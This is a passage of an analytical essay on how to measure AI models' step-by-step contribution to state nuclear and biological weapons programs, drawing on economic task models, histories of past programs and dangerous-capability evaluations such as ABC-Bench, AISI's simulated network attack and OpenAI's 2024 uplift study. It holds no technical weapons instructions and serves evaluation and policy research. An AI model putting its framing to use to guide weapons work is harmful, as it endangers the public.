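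Here n is the number of tasks, k is the amount of capital, such as machines and buildings, and α measures how strongly output responds to capital. B is output per worker with one unit of capital if everyone works perfectly. The important part is that the q values are multiplied together. Each task has its own q, which is the share of the product's maximum value that remains, on average, after a worker has done the task.

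A q of 0.95 might describe a worker who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise ruins the product, or one who always does it slightly badly, so that the product keeps 95% of its value. The first case is the same as the earlier model of success and failure. In the second, a program can finish but produce something unreliable or inferior, which a completion rate would not reveal.

Because the q values multiply, improving one step raises the product more when the other steps are good. If the other four steps are at 0.6, raising the fifth from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 0.04 to the product. If they are at 0.95, the same improvement adds 0.24, about six times as much. The product grows by a factor of 1.5 in both cases, so a report that gave only this ratio would hide the difference.

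A competent program with one weak step therefore has more to gain from help with that step than a group of novices does. But the program may not have a step that weak. If all five steps are at 0.95 and AI raises one to 0.98, the product rises only from 0.77 to 0.80. Whether a state program gains more than novices depends on whether the AI is good at a step the program does badly.

Kremer assumes that workers make mistakes independently of one another and that several low-skill workers cannot replace one high-skill worker. His examples for the second assumption include chefs and quarterbacks. The second assumption is more plausible for steps that depend on rare judgment than for steps such as cataloging records, where more people can usually get more done.

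In another version of the model, workers do the tasks in order and can stop when they find a mistake. The best workers then go to the later stages, because a mistake there destroys more valuable work. Kremer gives the example of Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he painted the face and hands. An AI model that makes occasional mistakes would likewise do the least damage in the early stages, if someone checks its work before passing it along. If nobody does, an early mistake is among the most damaging, because all the later work builds on it.

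### How AI changes the O-ring model

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. They call this the focus mechanism. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and can put more care into strategy.

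Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through the mathematics. A worker has h hours for n tasks and divides them equally, and the quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it. Before automation, output is

(a × h/n)^n

Suppose that machines take over m of the tasks and do each with quality θ. The worker now has h/(n − m) hours for each remaining task, and output is

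θ^m × (a × h/(n − m))^(n − m)

The worker has a 40-hour week and five tasks, and spends eight hours on each. If a machine takes over one task, the other four get ten hours each, and their quality rises by 25%. If the machine does its task as well as the worker did, output rises to 2.4 times what it was (1.25⁴). Output would stay level even if the machine did its task only 41% as well as the worker did.

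These effects are so large partly because quality in this model keeps rising in proportion to time. In practice, a task that someone already does well has little room to improve. If q cannot go above 1 and the worker starts at 0.9 on every task, extra time can raise output by at most 52%. Even with this limit, AI help with an easy task can improve a difficult one done without AI help, and a test of the easy task alone would not detect this.

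Gans and Goldfarb conclude that measures of how far AI can replace workers are inaccurate when they treat tasks as separate and add them up, because automating one task changes the value of automating others. Averaging a model's scores over the steps of a weapons program could mislead evaluators for the same reason.

The order of the steps matters as well. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study what happens when AI does several consecutive steps and a person checks only the final result. If one attempt takes t hours of the person's time to request and check, and the AI has chances q₁, q₂ and q₃ of getting the three steps right, the expected time is

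t / (q₁ × q₂ × q₃)

This formula also assumes that failures are independent and that the person repeats the process until it works.

In one example, three steps take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time, which can be read as hours. Requesting and checking one AI attempt at each step takes 25, 3.5 and 4 hours, and the AI's chances of success are 95%, 30% and 90%. Judged separately, only the third step is worth giving to the AI, and the total is 35.4 hours. But if the AI does all three in a row, the person only has to check the last step, and the expected total falls to 15.6 hours, even though the AI fails at the middle step 70% of the time.

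AI therefore saves more time when the steps it can do are next to each other. In another example, AI is fairly good at two steps and poor at two others. If the good and poor steps alternate, the fastest option is for people to do everything, which takes 28 hours. If the two good steps are adjacent, AI can do them together and the total falls to about 24 hours. Demirer and colleagues did not study weapons programs, but they find patterns consistent with this in ordinary occupations and business processes, where the steps AI does tend to be consecutive more often than chance would produce.

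Time savings can also increase suddenly, because a small improvement in AI may make it worthwhile to hand over a whole series of steps that people previously did themselves. Two models with similar scores on each step could therefore differ considerably in how much time they save, when only the better one is reliable enough to complete the series without checks between steps.

These results depend on the final check being quick and good at finding mistakes. An analyst can often rerun a calculation in an afternoon, but repeating the process until it works is impractical when the final check is a physical test that takes eight months. The argument for unchecked runs is therefore stronger for analysis, simulation and documentation than for work that leads straight into building something.

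### When freed staff can move to the bottleneck

A bottleneck is the step or resource that limits how fast or how well the whole program can proceed. In the hypothetical program, physical work is the longest step on the critical path. AI does not help with this work directly, but it frees people who might be able to help.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, considers two extremes, one where people can move freely from automated tasks to the remaining ones and one where each person can do only one task. The difference is large even in a small program. When simulation and documentation ran alongside procurement, AI shortened the calendar to 39 months and freed six person-months. If nobody can move, the program still takes 39 months.

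If the program can keep those six person-months until the physical work begins, and the newcomers are as productive as the person already there, the step takes 12 months instead of 18 and the whole program takes 33. If the newcomers are only half as productive, the step takes 15 months and the program takes 36. The same AI assistance, with the same score on every step, could therefore save three, six or nine months.

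People can move to the bottleneck when the work there can be divided and they have the skills for it or can learn them quickly. Preparing samples or entering data may meet these conditions. Moving is also easier when work reaches a natural break because, as Demirer and colleagues point out, handing over a finished design or a signed-off specification takes much less explanation than handing over something half done.

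Moving people to the bottleneck does not help if the bottleneck is a single machine that already runs all day, a late supplier, or a process that simply takes time. It also does not help if the step needs a rare skill that the freed staff lack. Six people who used to write reports cannot replace one specialist, and they may slow the specialist down by needing instruction. The program could instead use the money it saves to hire another specialist, if it can find one.

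The most favorable case is when the specialist at the bottleneck also does some of the work that AI can take over. Suppose the person doing the physical work spends a quarter of their time on records and reports. If AI halves that time, they can spend 87.5% of their time on the physical work instead of 75%, and the step takes about 15.4 months instead of 18. The program finishes 2.6 months earlier without anyone changing jobs, nearly as large a gain as from halving the entire analysis step.

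## What slowed past state weapons programs

Whether help with analysis, simulation or paperwork speeds up a weapons program depends on what is slowing it down. Scholars have reconstructed several past programs in enough detail to show which steps took the most time, but they disagree about the cause. Some emphasize practical skill and how a program organizes it, while others blame political leaders. Much nonproliferation policy assumes that materials and equipment are the main obstacle. Nearly all of this history predates modern AI, so it can show which steps were slow but not how much a language model would have helped with them.

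### How long a paper design took

The Nth Country Experiment came close to testing desk work alone. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory, one of the two US laboratories that design nuclear explosives, hired two physicists with new doctorates to produce a credible weapon design. They could use only public information and computer support (Wellerstein, 2012, *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*). A third physicist joined later. According to a State Department announcement in a collection from the National Security Archive, the three worked part-time and had a workable design in about three years.

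By the time the three physicists submitted their design in December 1966, the project had taken about three person-years, almost half of it spent on the final report and other documentation. A tool that halved the documentation work would have saved up to nine person-months, or about a quarter of the labor. Measured by labor saved, component-level assistance could have been very valuable to them.

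It would have been worth much less to a whole program. In 1952, the year Britain tested its first bomb, more than 1,000 people were working on the weapon itself, not counting industrial workers. A staff of that size does three person-years of work in about a day. The experiment also covered only work on paper, so the physicists did not have to make any parts, obtain any material or find out whether the device would work.

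### From a design to a working weapon

The British figure comes from MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), a collection that includes his study with Graham Spinardi of how people learn to build nuclear weapons. The two sociologists compared the histories of several programs and interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories. They concluded that tacit knowledge plays an important part in nuclear design and that written instructions alone are not enough.

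The founders of Los Alamos badly underestimated the work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The physicists had understood much of the basic science from the start, but many of the hardest problems turned out to be practical engineering problems.

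Later nuclear weapons programs took longer than the American one, even though their scientists knew that a bomb was possible and, in some programs, knew a great deal about how the Americans had built theirs.

| Program | Start | First test | Years | Help from an earlier program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed description of the American bomb, obtained by spying |
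| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | Scientists who had worked on wartime production of materials, but not on design |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | Soviet training and technology, but no full design |

The Soviet team began by trying to copy the American bomb. Although the team had a description of it, they still had to create an industry, train people and repeat the calculations and experiments. When the lead designer requested 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number.

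The British also tried to make a copy. Their scientists had left the written records at Los Alamos, so they had to repeat experiments to recover the numerical results. Other government organizations were slow to release skilled staff. A complete archive would have saved the British some work, which suggests that good records can shorten a program. But the Soviet experience suggests that the saving is limited.

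Livermore is a useful comparison because it had few of the usual shortages. When the laboratory opened in 1952, it had access to the US stock of nuclear material, and cleared staff could read what Los Alamos had written. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and it had no success until March 1955. Part of the delay came about because Livermore chose not to copy Los Alamos's designs.

### When computing was scarce and when it was not

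Calculation was a bottleneck for the first programs. At Los Alamos, a group made up largely of scientists' wives spent weeks doing arithmetic on hand-operated machines, and the British team did similar work by hand around 1950. Faster simulation would have helped both programs but would not have solved their engineering problems.

By the 1980s the American laboratories had some of the world's fastest computers and simulation programs of up to a million lines. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they still relied on judgment to decide which results to trust. They considered a prediction of a test's explosive force "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the measurement. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee estimated that the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Another had tried to write a classified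 textbook of everything a designer knows, but found he could not.

These designers had a reason to stress their own judgment. Many opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and the claim that computers could not replace experience supported their case. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this but point out that the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have wanted to defend the software, did not claim it was sufficient either.

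Weapons designers spent some of their time on paperwork from production plants, which reported nicks and scratches on parts and asked whether each defect mattered. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 of these requests a month for each weapon system. A reliable tool for sorting them would have saved time for the scarcest people in the program. However, judging which defects matter takes years to learn, so the tool might have been useful only for preparing the files.

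### Materials and equipment

Except for Livermore, every program in the table had to produce its own nuclear material while it worked on the weapon, so the dates do not show how long design takes by itself. MacKenzie and Spinardi say they cannot tell how quickly the design work would have gone if the material had been available from the start. Where production takes longer than design, it determines how soon the weapon is ready. The wartime US program, for example, had enough enriched uranium for one bomb in August 1945 and would not have had enough for another until January 1946, according to Dennis in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*.

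Dennis, writing in a CIA journal, nevertheless doubts that material and equipment are enough. China reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, but he concludes that this did little to speed up the program because Pakistani scientists still had to learn how to build the weapon. Libya tried to buy an entire production system from the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan, but it is unclear who in Libya could have operated it. The accounts of both cases rest partly on news reports. If they are accurate, some programs remained slow even after outsiders had offered them material or equipment.

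On this view, missing tacit knowledge slows a program but does not stop it. Dennis expects a program without this knowledge to fail more often in the early stages, spend more and take longer. An AI model could therefore help such a program by preventing some of those early failures, even if the program could have succeeded without the model.

### Iraq's nuclear program

Iraq offers the best historical evidence on desk work because its weapons program already had plenty of what AI help with that work would supply. The program began in the mid-1970s and had not produced a bomb by 1991, when the Gulf War gave international inspectors unusually full access to it. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe a well-funded, high-priority effort with ample computing power and some weapons-related software. Its staff had searched the open literature thoroughly and successfully. Iraq had also bought much of the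 equipment it wanted, although foreign governments intercepted some orders.

Iraq's nuclear weapons program lost time for two main reasons. In 1981 Israel bombed the reactor that may have been its intended source of plutonium, which left the program dependent on enriching uranium, a considerably harder task. It also lacked skilled people, which slowed both enrichment and weapon design. Iraqi designers had produced at least five designs, each better than the one before, but had not settled on a practical one.

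These shortages did not include computing or clerical labor. More of either would probably have saved Iraq little time, because the enrichment plants would still have been behind schedule.

Iraq was short of people who could interpret results and notice mistakes, and the computers of the time could not do this work. A language model that can discuss unexpected results could relieve this kind of shortage if its advice is good enough. Iraq's history is therefore a stronger reason to doubt the value of faster calculation than to doubt the value of advice.

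### How leaders slowed their own programs

A shortage of skilled people may itself result from bad management. Hymans notes in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* that at least half of the nuclear weapons projects begun after 1970 have failed, and even the successful ones generally took far longer than expected. Over the same period, nuclear knowledge and equipment spread around the world and computers became much cheaper. If information or calculation had been the main bottleneck, programs should have become faster. The comparison is loose because the countries that tried later differed from those that tried first.

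The political scientist Hymans attributes the slow progress of past nuclear weapons programs to how rulers in many developing countries treat their scientists. In his argument, as summarized in Foreign Policy In Focus' *When Nuclear Weapons Programs Fail to Ripen*, leaders try to get results by coercion, and technical staff lose their sense of professionalism. Decisions become political, staff learn to avoid drawing attention to themselves, and laziness, corruption and blame shifting become common.

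Money does not seem to explain why some weapons programs did better than others. Outside the Beltway's *Iran Nukes* quotes Hymans's observation that China's program did fairly well during a famine, while Iraq's and Libya's failed despite oil wealth and decades of spending.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, another political scientist, argues instead in Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* that the Iraqi and Libyan programs were neither micromanaged nor closely monitored. Some of Libya's staff stayed away because of the commute, and others had taken second jobs because their pay was low. Laboratories stood empty when the program was supposed to be growing. In her account, which CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* also presents, Saddam Hussein fragmented the Iraqi state and Muammar Gaddafi dismantled Libya's institutions, so neither state could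 easily oversee a large technical project.

Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about whether the leaders interfered too much or supervised too little, but AI help with desk work would be worth little in either case. Faster simulations would not help much in a program whose engineers are absent. If frightened managers exaggerate their progress, an AI system could help them write reports faster but would not make the reports more accurate. The O-ring model implies that a well-run program should gain more from the same AI system than Libya would have.

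### The Soviet biological program

The case for skill and organization is, if anything, stronger in biology. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues from the American and Soviet programs that a state can gather the necessary information and expertise and still fail. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) contains reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's later book on the subject and her reply. One reviewer, Philip Egert, links her work to Kathleen Vogel's, which criticizes threat assessments for focusing on technology and neglecting the social conditions in which people use it.

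The Soviet program began about 20 years before the American one, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says the two had achieved similar results by the 1960s. After signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly continued its program and greatly expanded it. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization, ran much of the work from the 1970s onward. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the program failed to produce weapons based on genetic engineering in its last two decades, despite enormous spending on people and facilities.

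She blames several causes that reinforced one another. Stalin's support for the biologist Trofim Lysenko had already removed many competent scientists. Later, the security service and the Communist Party interfered in scientific questions. Secrecy and long distances between the program's sites kept successful methods at one facility from spreading to the others. Staff were under pressure to follow the correct procedures, and some falsified results.

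More analysts or clerks would not have solved these problems. A searchable archive could have helped one facility learn from another, but the facilities did not share their work partly because of secrecy, and the archive would also have contained the false results.

No single management failure explains what slowed all of these programs. The US program had some advantages, but it was a low priority and was repeatedly reorganized. After almost three decades, it had not produced a weapon that suited the military. South Africa's program was free of political interference, which its director used to enrich himself.

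Hymans, who also reviewed the book, thinks Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the Soviet program look too hopeless. He asks how such a badly organized program accomplished anything, and suggests that its size and fragmentation may have protected scientists from Moscow. She replies that the scientists had little autonomy, and that some progress came from facility directors and political figures who worked around the system. Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, points out that a program with so many problems is a poor test of whether the technology itself was the obstacle. This seriously limits the Soviet case as a basis for predicting what a well-organized program could do with better tools.

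### The argument that tacit knowledge matters less

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for RAND, a US research organization, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier and may give a false sense of security. They examine past efforts to write down laboratory procedures, as well as cases such as a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to make an explosive. From these they identify elements of technical success that a language model can put into words. They also report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a difficult biology laboratory task, and conclude that models can already guide a motivated person toward a biological weapon.

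Much of the disagreement depends on what "tacit" means. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes know-how that experts could put into words, but usually pass on in person, from skill that nobody can express adequately. Brent and McKelvey have a strong case about the first kind. A model trained on enough related material might explain how to recognize a common mistake even if experts have never written this down. It is much harder for a model to supply a skill that people acquire only by practicing.

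The amount of hands-on skill a technique requires can also change. Dennis gives the example of a common method for copying DNA, which required a technician with "golden hands" until manufacturers built much of that skill into a machine. MacKenzie and Spinardi likewise accept that commercial equipment and software have made nuclear weapons easier to develop, but they cite Iraq as evidence that the equipment still needs skilled users.

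Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applied a similar argument to AI in a podcast that George Mason University (2024) summarizes. In her view, new tools do not remove the knowledge barrier, because they create new problems that take new expertise to solve. This answers part of Brent and McKelvey's argument, though she made it nearly two years before theirs. Her point is less persuasive if the same model can also teach people how to use the new tools.

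The evidence from Brent and McKelvey is also limited, because a model can explain a task accurately without a person being able to complete it, and because making an explosive is different from working with living organisms. The low completion rates in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues fit the view that hands-on work remains difficult. The difference between explaining a task and completing it matters less for a state program, whose staff already have practical skills and may need only the explanation.

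Brent and McKelvey recommend benchmarks based on the structure of a task, which would test a model's ability to guide people through each of the main elements of success. But in her reply to her reviewers, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that biological programs, unlike nuclear ones, do not pass through clear milestones, and that looking at stages in isolation gives a distorted picture of progress. A product that passes one stage may not survive the next. Evaluators who score biological work step by step would therefore also have to check whether the output of each step is good enough for the people who must use it next.

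## Scoring AI contributions step by step

An evaluation can credit a model for useful work on a job the model cannot finish, but the score depends on what the model receives at each step. Suppose a school asks a model to work out the cost of painting a hall. The hall is 20 meters long and 10 meters wide, with walls 3 meters high. Doors and windows take up 30 square meters, the walls need two coats, and a liter of paint covers 10 square meters. Paint comes in five-liter tins that cost $40 each. The model's only mistake is to count one long wall and one short wall instead of two of each.

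| Step | Correct answer | Model's answer from correct inputs | Model's answer from its own earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall area | 180 m² | 90 m² | 90 m² |
| Area to paint | 150 m² | 150 m² | 60 m² |
| Paint for two coats | 30 liters | 30 liters | 12 liters |
| Tins | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Cost | $240 | $240 | $120 |

If the evaluator supplies the correct answer to each earlier step, the model gets only the first of the five steps wrong. If the model has to continue from its own answers, every figure is wrong and the school buys half the paint it needs, even though the model still does the last four calculations properly. A caretaker who notices the mistake can correct the first figure and have the model redo the rest, so the model is useful only to someone who checks its work.

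The position of the mistake matters too. If the model went wrong only at the last step, it would score four out of five whether it worked from correct inputs or from its own answers. Some early mistakes also don't change the final answer. A model that put the wall area at 178 square meters would still order six tins, because shops sell only whole tins. A strict test of the first step would fail that model even though its order was right.

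Evaluators could score the paint order in at least five ways:

| Method | What the evaluator supplies | What the evaluator scores | Result for the paint order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones | The original task | Intermediate results that meet a set standard | 0 of 5 |
| Furthest step reached | The original task | The last step completed before the first failure | No steps |
| Each step from correct inputs | The right answer to every earlier step | Each step separately | 4 of 5 |
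| The chain on the model's own outputs | The original task | The final result | Fail |
| AI added or removed at one step | The same project, with people doing the other steps | The change in the final result | Wrong only if AI does the first step and nobody corrects it |

### Milestones

To score milestones, an evaluator chooses intermediate results in advance, writes a check for each and adds up the credit. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, did this for 46 long computer tasks in areas such as software engineering and scientific computing. Each of a task's K milestones gets a score r between 0 and 1 and a weight w, and the score for the task is

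R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

The weights are equal by default, but the final goal can count for more. If a task has four milestones and the last one counts double, a model that completes only the first three gets an R of 3/5, or 0.6.

Partial credit separated models that a pass-or-fail test would have ranked as equals. Ten of the 17 models did not fully complete any task. Across all the runs, 6.4% scored at least 0.95, 30.8% scored below 0.05, and the remaining 62.8% fell in between. One model, Kimi K2.6, never reached 0.95 but scored between 0.75 and 0.95 on five tasks. A near miss may still be of little use if the missing part is the hard part, so the choice of milestones and weights is very important.

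Evaluators also have to decide how much a failed milestone should lower the score. *MemoryArena* (2026), a benchmark of linked tasks, measures the share of subtasks that a model passes and also gives a softer score with partial credit within each subtask. Under the much stricter rule in Mind2Web 2, another benchmark, failing any critical item reduces the score to zero. *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests models on slide presentations, replaces that rule with a gentler one because the strict rule often gave no credit for real progress. For help with weapons work, the strict rule is probably better when the user is a novice who cannot repair a critical fault, and the gentler one when the user is an expert who can.

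Scoring milestones in a fixed order can penalize a model for taking a different but valid route. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, avoids this by scoring the state of the computer at the end. It has about 27 checkpoints per task, which a model can meet in any order.

Scoring the final state also prevents a model from keeping credit for progress that it later undoes. *PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) built pairs of runs that ended with the same goals met. For 15 of the 18 tasks, it was possible to build a pair in which one run had also met extra goals along the way and then reversed them. On those tasks, a scoring rule that kept the best point reached scored the run with the reversed goals higher by an average of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rules based on the final state gave both runs the same score by design. The test is small and artificial, but the problem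 could easily arise in a long project where people revise earlier work. Final-state scoring has a drawback in physical work, since a later step may use up a good intermediate product.

With component-level assistance, people do much of the work, so a team that reaches a milestone may have done so without any help from the model. Yang and colleagues tried rules that gave credit only if the model itself had caused the result. These rules made no difference in their tests, but only four of the test cases were designed to examine this issue.

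### The furthest step reached

An ordinal score records how far someone got through an ordered series of steps, which need not be equally far apart. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a score of this general kind for a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network. Given the same allowance of text to read and write, a model from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps, and one from February 2026 completed 9.8. In AISI's later testing, a newer model completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The step count had therefore shown substantial progress before models could reliably finish the attack.

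Evaluators have to hold the model's resources constant for such comparisons. Increasing the text allowance tenfold improved performance by up to 59%, so a higher count may come from a larger allowance rather than a better model.

Averages of step numbers can also mislead, because moving from step 9 to step 10 might take a minute or a month. Ordinal regression doesn't treat the steps as equal in size. In its most common form, it estimates a single odds ratio for getting at least as far as any given step. If that ratio is 2 and 50% of people without AI reach a step, about 67% of people with AI would reach it. Hong and colleagues used ordinal regression in their laboratory trial because many of their milestones came too late in the sequence to separate people who had made early progress from people who had made none.

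One odds ratio for the whole sequence can hide that AI helps a lot at the start and not at all near the end. The method also doesn't measure skill at the steps after a blocked one, so a model that fails at step two but would be excellent at the later steps gets the same score as one that would fail at all of them.

### Testing steps from correct inputs

Testing each step from correct inputs solves the blocked-step problem, because a failure at one step does not affect the score at another.

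*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to biology. Its three computer-based tasks correspond to steps on one possible path to harm. A model attempts each task separately and gets partial credit for each criterion it meets. Biologists with doctorates or equivalent experience averaged between 0.20 and 0.33 out of 1, and all eight models beat the median expert on every task they did not refuse. The best models scored 1.00 on two of the tasks and 0.78 on the third.

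The comparison probably favors the models, because the experts had to write code for work they would normally do with specialized software or by hand. The three tasks also leave out many steps of weapons development, and no model had to use its own result from one task in another.

To see why this matters, let a be the chance that a model gets a step right when its input is correct, and let b be the chance that it gets the step right anyway when its input is wrong, because it notices and repairs the fault. If xᵢ is the chance that the work is correct after step i, then

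xᵢ = a × xᵢ₋₁ + b × (1 − xᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the original input is correct and a is 0.9. If a model never repairs an earlier error, b is 0 and its work is correct after five steps 59% of the time. If another model repairs half of the errors it receives, b is 0.5 and its work is correct about 84% of the time. A test that uses only correct inputs measures a but not b, so both models would get the same score. Evaluators could measure b by planting mistakes in the input and checking how often the model corrects them.

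People or equipment can also help the model catch its errors. In a laboratory check of one ABC-Bench task, a person ran a model's code on a robot and passed any error messages back to the model. The model fixed each problem in a single revision, and all three runs succeeded. Liu and colleagues report a higher success rate than in the simulated version, where the model did not always check its own work. A test without such feedback can therefore understate how useful a model would be to a team that can provide it.

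### When better steps do not finish the job

Running the chain on the model's own outputs lets early mistakes affect later steps. Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents*, compared this method with testing from correct inputs. They trained four small open models further on customer-support conversations, and tested each model before and after this training on 84 new conversations containing 542 decisions. At each decision, the model had to either write a reply or use a software tool.

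In one test, the models received the correct conversation up to each decision, and another AI model judged what they did next. Their average success rate rose from 28.5% before training to 47.7% afterward. In the other test, they had to continue from their own earlier replies and actions. Of the 84 conversations, 77 required tools, and before training no model completed any of these. After training, one model completed eight, another completed three, and the other two completed none. When an AI judge also checked whether the model had met the customer's goal without breaking company policy, no model succeeded in any of the 77.

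The training mostly improved the models' writing. The success rate for replies rose by 25 percentage points, while the rate for tool use rose by only 6. Replies made up 376 of the 542 decisions, and the smallest Gemma model's overall score doubled even though its share of exactly correct tool calls fell from 3% to zero. An evaluation of weapons work could mislead in the same way if it had many questions on documentation and only a few on the program's bottleneck.

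Weak tool use may explain most of the failures in Laskar and colleagues' study, though they point to early errors that carry forward. Even when given correct inputs, the best model made exactly the right tool call only 18% of the time. The conversations required about two calls on average, and with 18% accuracy per call, the model would get both right about 3% of the time. The models did better than that partly because they could retry failed calls. The study is therefore stronger evidence that an average can hide a weak step than that errors spread between steps.

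The strict chain test may also have rejected some good work, since it accepted only tool calls that matched a reference. All four models were small and much weaker than the leading models of 2026, so their low completion rates are weak evidence of what current models can do. Still, the results show that step scores can improve greatly while the amount of completed work barely increases.

In a chain test, once the model makes a mistake, its later answers are little evidence of how well it would have handled correct inputs. Running the same tasks with correct inputs supplied at each step shows which steps the model can do, and comparing the two sets of results shows how much worse it does when it has to work from its own results.

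### Adding or removing AI at one step

Evaluators can measure how much AI at one step improves a whole project by randomly assigning some teams to use AI at that step only, then comparing the final results of teams with and without it. This is the most direct test of component-level assistance, but the gain depends on whether teams also have AI at the other steps.

In a hypothetical two-step project, people have a 50% chance of success at each step without AI and a 90% chance with it. The project succeeds only if both steps do.

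| Where the team has AI | Chance that the project succeeds |
|---|---|
| Neither step | 25% |
| First step only | 45% |
| Second step only | 45% |
| Both steps | 81% |

For a project that uses no AI, adding it to the first step raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points. For a project that already uses AI at both steps, removing it from the first step lowers the chance by 36 points.

Averaging the two gives each step 28 points, which together make up the full gain of 56 points. This way of dividing a joint gain is called the Shapley value, after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. With more than two steps, it averages over every order in which a team could add AI. Five steps have 32 possible combinations of AI and no AI, so testing them all is practical for short computer tasks but hardly for months of laboratory work. A smaller test would use AI at every step, at no step, and at a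 few steps that evaluators think might be bottlenecks.

AI help is also hard to confine to one step. Someone who has AI while analyzing data may ask it about the simulation that comes next, or remember its advice when they reach later steps. Evaluators can reduce this problem by giving each step to a different person, although a real team might well share advice. A test with a separate time limit for each step would also miss a benefit of saving time. In the O-ring model, people who save time on one task can do their other tasks better.

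The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was not designed to isolate single steps. Participants had AI for the whole trial or not at all, chose which tasks to attempt, and had to finish some tasks before starting others. The researchers therefore could not cleanly separate AI's effect on a task from the effects of timing and of which participants had reached that task.

### OpenAI's 2024 study

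OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) was an early attempt to measure AI help at separate stages of weapons work. It involved 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Each participant completed five written research tasks, one for each stage from ideation to release.

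Specialists scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether they included the key steps) and completeness (whether they included the necessary details). They also scored how innovative the answers were. OpenAI recorded how long each task took and asked participants how difficult they found it.

Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than experts without it. For students, the gains were 0.25 and 0.41 points. OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-4 saved time on the tasks, which took about 20 to 30 minutes each. It concluded that the model provided at most a mild uplift in accuracy, and that the study was too small to be conclusive.

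None of the differences were statistically significant, partly because OpenAI had split the results into so many comparisons. Researchers who make many comparisons will find some apparent effects by chance, so they usually require stronger evidence for each one. The simplest correction divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. Five stages, five measures and two groups of participants make 50 comparisons, which would reduce the level to 0.1%. OpenAI notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested nothing else. Researchers can avoid some of this loss of statistical power by choosing one overall measure in advance and treating the results for each stage as supporting detail.

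A participant who missed a basic step got no accuracy points for the more advanced steps that followed in the same stage, but mistakes did not carry over to other stages. OpenAI based every stage on a different biological agent so that nobody would learn a complete process, which also meant that no answer could serve as the input to the next stage. The study was therefore closer to a test of separate steps than of the chain, although its tasks covered the whole process.

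The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some time dealing with its refusals. The experts' larger gains therefore do not show that expertise makes AI more useful.

Models have improved greatly since then. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI later classified ChatGPT Agent as having high capability in biology because it might meaningfully help novices. The 2024 result is a poor guide to current models, but the study's method of comparing people stage by stage is still useful.

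### Dividing a whole domain into tasks

Step scores can cover only the steps that evaluators have thought to include. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) set out to list these steps systematically for bacterial weapons. Their five-level framework divides nine broad categories of activity into 27 elements, and those into 117 tasks. The fourth level is 1,361 questions that someone might need to answer for these tasks, and the fifth is the exact prompts that an evaluator gives to a model.

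Ten biosecurity specialists helped develop the categories and identify tasks. Both specialists and people with little or no technical background in biology wrote the questions, because a novice and a state program would ask different things. The researchers then removed questions that people could easily answer without AI, which gives the test a rough baseline. They share the full task list only with vetted users because it could serve as a blueprint.

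The specialists labeled each task as essential or helpful, and as technical, operational or both. They also noted whether it applied to every program or only to some. An evaluator could use these labels to decide how much each failure matters. A model that cannot help with an optional task may still be very useful, and a program might avoid a difficult task by taking another route.

Grouping the questions can also reveal differences that are not visible in a total score. Ackerman and colleagues give the example of two models that answer 40 and 50 out of 100 questions. If the questions fall into ten groups of ten, the first model might answer four in every group, while the second answers all the questions in five groups and none in the rest. The totals don't show which model would help a particular team more, because that depends on what the team cannot already do.

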